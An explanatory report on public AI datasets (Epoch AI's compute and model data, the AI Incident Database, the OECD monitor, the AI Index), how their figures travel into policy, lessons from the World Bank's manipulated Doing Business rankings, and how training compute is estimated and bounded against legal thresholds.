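# Building trustworthy public datasets on AI progress and risk

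## Which public datasets track AI, and how do their figures reach policy?

Public datasets on artificial intelligence (AI) record how much computation went into AI models, how the models score on tests, what harm people have linked to them, and how much money their makers raise and earn. Much of what governments, journalists and researchers believe about the pace and danger of AI comes from a few of these datasets. One nonprofit keeps the main public figures on computation, two named editors handle submissions to the best-known database of AI incidents, and a university institute publishes the yearly report where many readers see data from both.

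AI companies largely decide for themselves what to disclose, and lately they have disclosed less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they make public. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about training data and computing resources. Dataset maintainers therefore work from papers, press reports, satellite images, building permits and leaks, and estimate much of the rest.

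### The main collections

The main source for compute and models is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that dates from 2021. Its AI Models database covers models from 1950 onwards and gives, where it can, each model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication). An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Coverage is uneven, with 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010, as of June 2026. Epoch labels models "frontier" if they ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, and "large-scale" if they took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, a fixed threshold that also appears in some AI regulation. Companion datasets cover computing clusters, chips and data centres.

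A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from official leaderboards and primary sources, keeping the two in separate tables. It uses both to calculate a capability index, a single number for a model's ability, fitted statistically from its scores on many benchmarks. Two other platforms strongly influence opinion about which model leads. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, including 6,000 questions on factual reliability, and Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare pairs of answers. Stanford HAI points out that the vast majority of these platforms' evaluations concern reasoning, coding, mathematics or work with images and other media. The public record therefore contains much more information about models' capabilities than about their safety.

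An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. Databases differ on whether near-harm counts, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) includes it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) traces the project to late 2018, when he set out to give AI failure records like those in aviation. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what enters. The AIID lists two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and all anonymous contributors combined with 156, so one person's reading habits have a large effect on what the database contains.

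The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, has automated the same job with its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry supplies clusters of news articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm but did not. The monitor collects far more widely than the AIID, but the OECD does not independently verify the articles. The live page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is still labelled "beta", and the OECD asks readers there not to report the contents as its official views.

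For financial figures on AI, most readers turn to the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026), and has a chapter on the economy and eight others on subjects from research to public opinion. Epoch AI's company data are narrower and closer to the source. Epoch takes them from company disclosures, executives' statements and the press, and has no formal criteria for which companies to cover.

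| Dataset | Operator | Public since | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Models | Epoch AI | 2022 | 3,545 models (June 2026) | CC BY |
| Benchmarking Hub | Epoch AI | November 2024 | Capability index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks | CC BY; imported results keep their own licences |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | November 2020 | Incident numbers up to 1,828 (November 2026) | MIT licence for the code; full database free to download |
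| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | 2023 | About 19,027 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | OECD terms; news articles remain their owners' property |
| AI Index | Stanford HAI | 2017 | Nine chapters | CC BY-ND |
| AI Companies | Epoch AI | September 2025 | 11 companies, 74 revenue records, 60 funding rounds | CC BY |

Under a CC BY licence, a reader who finds a mistake in a table can correct it and publish the new version, with credit to the original. CC BY-ND allows copying but not sharing altered versions. The AIID's figure of 1,828 is a serial number, not a checked total.

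### How a figure travels

A figure usually passes through five stages on its way to policy: an event or disclosure, a source document, a database entry, an annual report or chart site, and finally a speech, article or law.

A small accident in Japan shows the first three stages. On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus on a trial service in Toyooka swerved to avoid an oncoming large vehicle and hit a stone wall. The city posted a notice giving the time, place and number of passengers, and said that nobody was hurt and the cause was still unknown. The AI Incident Database now lists the event as Incident 1825. The fourth stage has not happened yet. Stanford HAI charts the database's yearly totals, so if the next edition of its report follows the last one, the accident will add one to the 2026 total. A minister who quotes that total will be counting the accident the same as a death, even though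 nobody will have made an error in recording or charting it.

Compute figures reach policy differently, because many of them do not exist before the third stage. A developer may disclose only the chips and the length of a training run, and Epoch's staff work out the total compute. Anyone tracing that total to its source can check only the inputs and the method, because the developer did not disclose a total.

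Epoch, the AIID and the OECD write their entries from source documents. Others mostly republish existing data. Stanford HAI takes its data on notable models from Epoch and warns that they are not a census of all AI models. Its incident charts come from the AIID and the OECD. Our World in Data, a nonprofit chart site based in Oxford, redraws Epoch's series for a general audience. A third group reworks what others collected. The tracker in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify AIID reports, each under five taxonomies. These groups overlap somewhat, since Epoch also republishes other people's benchmark results and Stanford HAI conducts a business survey with McKinsey.

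The AI Index and Our World in Data both use Epoch's data on notable models. A journalist who finds the same trend on all three sites therefore has only one independent source for it, and any gap in Epoch's coverage will be in all three.

### Who relies on the figures

Epoch AI (2026) lists a Federal Reserve research note on AI competition in advanced economies and the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI* among notable mentions of its work in 2025. It also reports paid consultations with the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. It quotes a policy specialist at the KIRA Center, who describes a study of Germany's compute strategy that "relied heavily" on Epoch's cluster data and informed conversations with senior policymakers. Epoch chose these examples itself. They are good evidence that official bodies read its figures and sometimes pay for its advice, but weak evidence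 that any particular figure changed a decision.

The OECD uses its monitor, AIM, in its own policy work. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. Definitions from incident databases also reach policy. According to McGregor, the AIID helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework for incidents, which in turn led to work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. Policymakers may well rely on these definitions for longer than on any yearly total, because a definition that enters a standard determines what later databases count.

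### Terms for reading a record

Values in these databases are reported, estimated or imputed. A reported value was published by a party to the event. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit gave its 2016 staff as 52 on a US tax form, and Epoch AI copied the number. Compilers calculate an estimated value from facts about the thing being measured, as when Epoch AI derives training compute from a model's hardware and training time. An imputed value is inferred from other variables because nobody reported it, as when Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. All three can appear in the same spreadsheet column, so a user who downloads the column without the notes cannot tell them apart.

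An inclusion rule is a written test for whether a model, event or deal enters a database. Subsets of a database have these rules too, and small differences in wording can change the count. For a "highly cited" notable model, the threshold is 1,000 citations on Epoch's main page but 5,000 in its detailed documentation, so a paper with 2,000 citations meets only the first threshold.

A vintage is the state of a dataset on a given date, before later revisions. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists among them an alleged wrongful arrest from June 2021. The count for 2021 therefore depends on the download date. A single website can also show figures from different vintages. The overview in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives the database's size as "over two thousand" models, while a summary page elsewhere on the site gives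 more than 3,200 and the main page more than 3,500.

A break in series is a point where the method or definition changed, so values before and after it are not comparable. An older version of Epoch AI's page defined frontier models as the top five by training compute at release, while the current version uses the top ten. A chart that joined counts from the two versions would show a jump in the number of frontier models caused only by the change in definition.

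### Three ways to be misled

Some figures are wrong. When the OECD launched its monitor, it described a feed of 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. Its current methodology page describes a feed of over 150,000 articles a day. The same number now refers to articles instead of sources, and the daily volumes differ by a factor of more than six. Unless the feed shrank, at least one description is mistaken. Estimates can be even further off. Epoch marks its least certain compute figures as accurate only to within a factor of 30 in either direction. The remedy is to check the source document, or the calculation if no document gives the number.

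A figure can also be accurate but measure something other than what it is cited for. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion as of 29 September 2026. According to Epoch AI's record, this figure came from an investor analysis that tried to add revenue which cloud partners earned and did not share with OpenAI. A later *Financial Times* report replaced it, and Epoch's entry is now titled "OpenAI September 50B". The $70 billion figure may be reasonable as a measure of what customers spend on OpenAI's technology through all sellers, but it is far too high for OpenAI's own revenue. Readers make the same mistake with countries when they take private investment for total spending. Stanford HAI cautions that private figures likely understate China's total, because Chinese government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Readers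 have to check a figure's definition against the claim it supports, because a better source would not prevent this kind of mistake.

Comparing two accurate figures can mislead if they cover different periods. The AI Index's policy chapter compares about $20.4 billion of US public investment in AI with $285.9 billion of US private investment, a private-to-public ratio of 14 to one. The public figure covers contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while the private figure covers 2025 alone. Stanford HAI prints both periods, but a reader who remembers only the ratio will greatly underestimate the gap in annual investment. Spread evenly over twelve years, the public money comes to $1.7 billion a year, which makes the ratio nearly 170 to one. This correction is rough, since public spending surely varied from year to year. A proper one would need public and private figures for the same year.

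## What went wrong with development indicators, and what was changed?

Figures on national economies also contain estimates, gaps and changes of method, and economists have had decades to learn how these figures go wrong. The best-documented failure is Doing Business, a World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company. The Bank published it every year from 2003 to 2019 and cancelled it in 2021 after an investigation into altered data.

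### What Doing Business measured

The last edition of *Doing Business* ranked 190 economies on 41 indicators under ten topics, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. According to the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), about 490,000 data points went into the scores each year. Staff sent questionnaires to respondents in each country, coded the answers, ran three in-house checks and circulated a draft to the rest of the Bank for comment. They converted the results into scores from 0 (a worst-practice benchmark) to 100 (the best practice in the world) and ranked countries by their average score.

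Governments took the rankings seriously. *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018) cites Rwandan reforms designed explicitly to improve the country's standing, and an order from India's prime minister to speed up reform after a poor result. This attention made the index influential and gave governments a reason to lobby the people who compiled it.

### The dispute over Chile

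In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the political motives of Bank staff might have tainted the rankings, and he apologised to Chile. According to a Reuters report in the Financial Tribune, Chile had fallen from 34th in 2014, when the socialist Michelle Bachelet took office as president, to 55th. Within days Romer withdrew the suggestion of manipulation and wrote that he had seen no sign of it. The method was still in question because the Bank had changed it substantially in three consecutive editions.

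In *Doing Business*, a post on his website, Romer recalculated the ranks using only the variables available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. By this method Chile fell five places, compared with 21 in the published ranks. Romer warned against reading much into single years, because between the last two editions Chile's rank fell under his fixed method and rose under the Bank's. At the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, Sandefur and Wadhwa did a similar exercise for 2006 to 2018 in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*. They also attributed most of Chile's movement to changes of method, but found much smaller discrepancies for most other countries.

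Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had directed the unit responsible, rejected the charge. In his reply, which appears in Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018), he accepted that new methods explained some of Chile's decline but pointed out that Chile had introduced two reforms over four editions, while Mexico had introduced eight and Colombia six. *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018), a World Bank response on the Center for Global Development's site, added that a 2013 outside review had asked for broader indicators. Both replies are reasonable defences against the charge of bias, but neither establishes how much of the decline came from changes in Chile and how much from the World Bank's changes in method.

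Morck and Shou, two economists at the University of Alberta, then audited the 2015 to 2017 editions. They recalculated the scores of Chile and 12 other economies from the original survey responses and found no manipulation. They also measured the effect of each change in method by comparing scores for the year before it, which the Bank had calculated under both the old and the new rules. Eight of the 11 changes lowered Chile's score on the relevant topic. A longer checklist cut its score for getting credit from 68.8 to 50.0, while a new measure raised its insolvency score from 31.5 to 47.0. The changes lowered Chile's overall score by 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 points in the three editions, compared with 0.9, 1.1 and 0.3 points for the average economy.

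By that comparison, Chile was hurt only slightly more than other countries. But a country's rank depends on the economies just above and below it, and a global average contains little information about those. Where scores are close together, a fraction of a point can move a country several places. The audit therefore provided much better evidence about intent than about how Chile's rank fell so far.

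Morck and Shou thought each change of method was reasonable on its own, but that together the changes had made the index less useful. They advised the Bank to address new concerns with new indicators and leave the old ones unchanged. They also thought the Bank's internal reviews made it "exceedingly improbable" that anyone could manipulate a single country's data. Staff had manipulated a country's data nearly eight months earlier, in the 2018 edition, which the audit did not cover.

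### The altered editions

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account. The law firm WilmerHale wrote it for the Bank's board after reviewing 80,000 documents and interviewing more than three dozen current and former employees. In 2017 the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries, including China, and senior Chinese officials were complaining about their country's rank. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The team approved that draft for printing on 16 October 2017.

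The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data added, which would have raised it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons, according to the investigators. The Bank also considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average, but the same rule would have raised other countries too. A small group then looked for individual entries that were open to "reasonable question" and would do the "least damage" elsewhere. They changed three, including one about a Chinese law on secured loans, which was convenient because experts disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had the same one. China went back to 78th, and the Bank published the report on 31 October.

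Anyone who checked only the entry on that law might have accepted it. The fault was in how the group chose that entry. They knew which result they wanted and looked for doubtful entries in only one country.

In the 2020 edition, the draft list of countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. The investigators found that Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report and by then a director in the Bank's research department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A check confirmed Jordan's data, so staff raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. The United Arab Emirates also gained slightly because its tax system was similar. Djankov also had the team leave out three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lowered that country's score.

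The Bank corrected the data for all four countries in December 2020. The ranks below come from Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business*, which also gives China's scores. Azerbaijan's scores are from Report.az's *World Bank*, Saudi Arabia's published score is from a World Bank fact sheet, and the corrected scores for the two Gulf states are from ICD's *Country Rankings*.

| Country | Edition | Published score and rank | Corrected score and rank |
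|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 65.3, 78th | 64.5, 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 71.6, 62nd | 70.9, 63rd |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | slightly above the corrected score, 16th | 80.8, 16th |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 76.7, 34th | 78.5, 28th |

The changes to China's and Saudi Arabia's scores were almost the same size, at 0.8 and 0.7 points, but China's rank changed by seven places and Saudi Arabia's by only one. Readers who saw only the ranks could not have known how small the change in China's score was.

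Those accused disputed much of this. Kim confirmed asking his staff where China would rank, but said they might have mistaken his interest for an instruction to improve the result. The investigators found no proof that he ordered any change. Georgieva denied bringing Djankov in. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes her statement, in which she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" concerning her role. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its board reviewed the matter in October 2021, said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in the job.

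Djankov said he had played no part in revising the 2018 edition and did not remember an email in which he approved the changes to China's data. He said the push on Saudi Arabia had come from two officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied asking for Jordan's removal. He said it was correct to omit Azerbaijan's reforms, because he distrusted its government, but said a manager had made the decision. The investigators did not believe that last claim.

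### Why the checks failed

Internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine reported pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done so. Across the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions, staff made 112 changes after the draft had circulated within the Bank. No manager outside the team had documented approval for any of them. Nine lacked an adequate written reason, and staff later reported those same nine as irregular. Five of the nine had passed all three in-house checks.

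The software made it easier to hide changes to the data. Eleven users, including some analysts and computer support staff, could unlock data after review, and the system neither alerted management nor recorded the unlocking. Machen and colleagues also describe staff on short contracts who were afraid to speak up because they might lose their right to stay in the United States. The team reported the changes only in June 2020, after Djankov had left.

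The pressure was also financial, because the Bank sold governments advice on improving their business rules, and a better rank was evidence that the advice had worked. Saudi Arabia was a significant customer. The investigators did not find that any country had bought a rank, but many employees told them about the conflict of interest.

### What replaced it

The World Bank (2021) announced the end of Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day it released the WilmerHale report. It keeps the corrected data and the audits in a public archive. The successor, Business Ready or B-READY, first covered 50 economies in 2024 and expanded to 101 in 2025. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* describes the 2025 edition as interim, with a fuller one to follow in 2026. B-READY adds surveys of firms to the expert questionnaires and scores public services as well as regulations. This partly addresses Sandefur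 and Wadhwa's objection that the old index measured the costs of regulation and none of its benefits.

The new report also scores the quality of regulations, public services and efficiency separately, and gives no overall ranking. Reuters still named Hungary, Estonia and Singapore as the three leaders in the headline of its story on the first edition (Lawder, *World Bank launches new business climate survey*).

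Publication rules have changed more. The World Bank's *General Methodology* commits the project to publishing detailed data and results that others can replicate. In December 2025, two reviewers at the Bank ran the project's code on a fresh computer and reproduced every chart, table and dataset that contained results (San Martin and Huryol, *B-READY 2025*, 2025). The public package includes all the code and some of the data. The rest of the data is restricted, but the package lists a digital fingerprint of each restricted file, so anyone who later gets access can tell whether the file has changed.

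These rules would catch a wrong formula or a late edit to a result, but not the change to China's score in 2017. The group altered the inputs, so the code would have reproduced the altered score. A file's fingerprint can reveal only changes made after the fingerprint was taken. Outsiders could detect altered inputs only if the Bank locked a copy of the coded data before managers saw the results and then explained every later difference.

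Some of the old problems remain. The Bank has been refining its method during the first three years and has issued a separate handbook for each edition, so early comparisons over time need the same care as Chile's did. Regional versions still depend on clients, because governments can pay for these studies and help choose the topics and locations, according to the World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025). The manual also has a section on dealing with undue pressure on data.

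### When honest figures change

Legitimate changes in method can alter a figure much more than the manipulation of Doing Business did. Statistical offices rarely measure a whole economy from scratch. They study its structure in detail in one base year, then update the estimate using indicators of each industry's growth. Industries that appear or expand later get too little weight until the office rebases, which means repeating the detailed study for a more recent year.

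In November 2010 Ghana moved its base year from 1993 to 2006, and its estimated gross domestic product (GDP) rose by about 60%, enough to lift it out of the World Bank's low-income group. In April 2014 Nigeria moved its base year from 1990 to 2010. Its estimated GDP for 2013 rose by 89%, to about $510 billion, and overtook South Africa's. The old accounts had largely missed mobile phones and the film industry. The revision made no Nigerian richer, but it cut every ratio with GDP as its denominator, such as public debt to GDP, by nearly half.

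The economic historian Morten Jerven had warned about such figures in *Poor Numbers* (2013). He argued that many African statistical offices lacked the money and staff to keep their accounts up to date, and that researchers based rankings and theories of growth on differences smaller than the likely errors. Some African statisticians objected strongly. Pali Lehohla, then South Africa's statistician-general, publicly attacked the book, and the UN Economic Commission for Africa withdrew an invitation for Jerven to speak. Critics said that he had visited too few countries and ignored reforms already under way. Nigeria's rebasing a year later gave some support to both sides, because the old figure had been badly wrong and Nigeria's own statisticians had corrected it.

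Economists can test whether revisions matter for research by rerunning old studies on new data. Simon Johnson and colleagues did this in *Is Newer Better?* (2013) with the Penn World Table, an academic dataset that converts countries' GDP into comparable prices. They compared versions 6.1 and 6.2, which used very similar raw data and almost the same methods. The two versions' lists of the ten slowest-growing African economies between 1975 and 1999 had only five countries in common. The published growth studies they reran held up across versions if they used averages over long periods, but were less reliable if they used annual data.

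Antonio Ciccone and Marek Jarociński asked in *Determinants of Economic Growth* (2010) which of 67 candidate factors explained growth between 1960 and 1996. Their statistical method tries many combinations of factors and gives more weight to those that fit the data well. They kept the method and the candidates fixed and changed only the version of the income data. Of the 25 factors that looked important with version 6.1 or 6.2 of the data, 13 looked important with only one of them. Research that began with stronger assumptions about which factors mattered was less sensitive to the revisions, but those assumptions may be wrong.

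Comparing versions cannot reveal an error that all of them share, such as a government's exaggeration of its own growth. Luis Martínez looked for such exaggeration in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) by comparing reported GDP with satellite measurements of light at night. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and no statistical office controls it. He found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, which would turn a true rate of 3% into about 4%.

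Light is a crude measure, because a country that moves from factories to services may grow without getting much brighter. The gap remained after Martínez accounted for many such differences. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker checks, which differences in lighting alone would not easily explain. However, the result concerns autocracies as a group, so it is weak evidence that any one country's figure for a given year is wrong.

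### Rules that official statistics adopted

Official statisticians try to agree on rules before anyone knows whom the figures will embarrass. The UN Statistical Commission adopted ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under them, agencies choose methods on professional grounds, publish their sources and methods, and keep data about individual people and firms confidential. Agencies may comment publicly when someone misuses their figures. The principles have no enforcement mechanism, so they work best where national law backs them.

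The IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, from 1996, sets more specific rules. Countries that join voluntarily agree to publish listed series at a set frequency and speed. They announce release dates in advance so that a minister cannot delay bad news until a convenient day. They also disclose which officials see figures before release and give notice of major changes in method. The IMF can act against seriously wrong data under its founding treaty, and it censured Argentina in 2013 over its inflation and GDP figures.

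Many statistical offices also have a revision policy, which sets out when routine revisions happen and how the office will announce corrections. Some institutions, including the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, archive every vintage of important series. Without such archives, researchers could not tell what a policymaker knew when making a decision.

Doing Business had few of these protections. Kim's office received the country rankings 20 days before publication, which left time to change them. Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank share no rankings outside the team until the report was final, have outsiders audit the data regularly, and write down its procedures. Written procedures mattered because staff knew that a late change of method in the 2020 edition broke the Bank's practice, but none could produce a written rule against it.

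### What carries over to AI data

The easiest of these safeguards to adopt is a written reason for every change to a published entry, with a date and a name. It matters more for AI databases than it did for Doing Business, because their maintainers edit continuously and have no yearly draft that others can compare with the final version. Given the nine unexplained changes at the World Bank, this seems like the place to start, though what else a record should include is a larger question.

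When a dataset's method changes, its publisher should release the old and new series side by side. Epoch AI could have kept publishing a count under its old definition of frontier models when it widened that definition, so that readers could separate growth in the field from the effect of the wider definition. Researchers who use these databases can apply the Penn World Table test by re-running their results on an older download. A trend that appears in one version but not the other is too fragile for a policy paper.

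An equivalent of night lights is harder to find for AI. Outsiders can check a company's claims about the size of a data centre against satellite images and building permits, because the company does not produce these records for investors. Outsiders usually have no comparable check on a company's revenue or internal safety incidents.

Development indicators are an imperfect comparison for AI data because AI has no statistical office with the legal power to collect data. A national office can usually require a firm to complete a survey and fine it for refusing. In exchange, the office promises to keep the answers confidential. Epoch AI and the AI Incident Database can only ask for information or look for evidence of what happened. They could adopt a release calendar and a revision policy, but these would not require a developer to disclose how much compute it used.

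AI data also describe very few firms. In Doing Business, an error in one country barely moved the average of 190 economies. Epoch's company dataset covers only 11 companies, and the largest of them dominate any total. A statistical office would often refuse to publish figures on so small a group, since readers could work out what each firm had reported. AI databases name the firms, which makes the figures more useful but removes any anonymity. Each company can see exactly how a disclosure will change its own entry. If one of the largest stops disclosing, the remaining firms are too few and too different to use for estimating its figures.

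## How is training compute estimated, and how wrong can the estimates be?

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page for its model database, describes three ways to estimate a model's training compute when the developer has not published it. Staff can multiply the speed of the chips by the time they ran, count the operations needed to train a model of that size, or infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores. They prefer to count operations because the hardware method usually requires guessing how much of their rated speed the chips reached.

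Epoch AI counts every operation the same, regardless of how many bits the numbers have. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but some papers count the pair as one, so copying their figures without converting them would halve the compute estimate.

### Chips and time

The calculation from hardware has four inputs:

training compute = number of chips × training time × rated speed per chip × utilisation

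A chip's rated speed is the manufacturer's stated maximum, in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Epoch AI works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. It did not give the number format. Epoch's staff assumed 16-bit numbers, since a large company was training the model in 2020, and this implies a rated speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. They also assumed 30% utilisation. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the sum is:

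2,500 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the chip type and the number of chip-days, and the other inputs can change the estimate a good deal. The V100 reaches 125 trillion FLOP/s only in its tensor cores, circuits that multiply 16-bit matrices. Without them, its rated speed is about 31 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and about 16 trillion for 32-bit numbers.

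| Number format | Total at 30% utilisation | Total at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 8.1 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit, no tensor cores | 2.0 × 10^21 | 3.4 × 10^21 |
| 32-bit | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^21 |

The choice of utilisation changes the total by a factor of 1.7, while the choice of number format changes it by a factor of eight. For ImageGPT the lower rows are unlikely, because OpenAI had strong reasons to use tensor cores. The uncertainty is more serious for small projects. MedBERT, a model for medical records, was trained for a week on a single V100, but its paper does not report the number format or whether training used tensor cores. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four, the same as the gap between the first two rows.

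### Counting the arithmetic

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To process one token, a word or piece of a word, a standard language model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic again. The total is six operations per parameter per token, which gives a widely used shortcut:

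training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a language model's training examples are tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count toward the compute estimate.

Epoch AI tests the layer-by-layer version of this method on the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. Adding up the layers gives about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. The researchers trained the model on batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion tokens. Tripling the per-token figure to include the backward pass and multiplying by the number of tokens gives a total of about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

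Using the paper's 213 million parameters, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18, about 37% more. Nearly all of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters that Epoch AI assigns to lookup tables, which need almost no arithmetic. This error is small compared with the uncertainty over number formats. The main weakness of counting is that it requires the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and developers of leading models often disclose neither.

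### Working back from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. Staff collect models with known compute and known scores, and fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. They then use the curves to find the compute that would normally produce the unknown model's scores. They repeat the fit with some results held back to see whether it still gives reasonable values, and combine the estimate with any evidence about the developer's chips. Epoch warns users to leave these imputed values out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

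This method assumes that the unknown model's developer turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the developers of the comparison models. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The assumption is weakest for the most advanced developers, because a company with better training methods can reach a high score with less compute. The method will then overestimate how much compute the company used.

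### How wide the error bands are

Epoch AI gives each record one of three confidence labels. Since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, each label has stood for a 90% interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside it. Before that, the labels had only verbal definitions. In the *Epoch Database Guide*, for example, "Speculative" meant an estimate that used several assumptions that could be wrong.

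| Label | Error in either direction | Range for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 |

An estimate can still be rated Confident if only the utilisation is unknown, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. MedBERT's record is rated Likely. OpenAI's GPT-4 is rated Speculative because Epoch AI estimated its hardware and training time from second-hand reports. One label covers a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain, so the compute figures in some Speculative records are more certain than the label suggests.

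A Speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP covers a thousandfold range. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model has a 50% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP and about an 86% chance of exceeding 10^25. To be 95% sure that a model exceeds 10^25, a reader would need a Confident estimate of 3 × 10^25 or a Speculative one of about 3 × 10^26.

Errors also distort counts of models above a compute threshold. Near the top of the range, there are usually more models just below a threshold than just above it, so random errors move more models over it than under it. Counts based on rough estimates therefore tend to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average.

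### Thresholds in law

Both of those lines appear in legislation. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, also used 10^26. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that large developers should face a threshold one tenth as high, which would match the EU's, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

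A developer knows its own total training compute, so its legal duties do not depend on Epoch AI's estimate. Outsiders need estimates to work out which companies a law covers and whether any of them has failed to come forward.

Even with perfect information, a model's compute total under the AI Act could differ from its total in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI explains in a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind that it adds up the compute for pretraining (learning to predict text) and post-training (later refinement, including practice at solving problems). It leaves out the compute that other models use to write artificial training data, but the AI Act includes it. Generating artificial data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, though phi-4 is an extreme case.

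Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", causes a bigger gap. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, and most rules count only the student's training. Some operations also contribute far more to ability than others, according to the joint article. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, the model it was likely built on, yet it scored 77% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Part of that gain came from letting o1 work for longer on each answer, which doesn't add to training compute.

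In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The first such model in its data was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch projected the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, the chips' price and speed, and the length of runs. It assumed that other models' compute relative to the largest run would follow roughly the same distribution as between 2010 and 2024, then drew random samples to estimate how many models would exceed the threshold.

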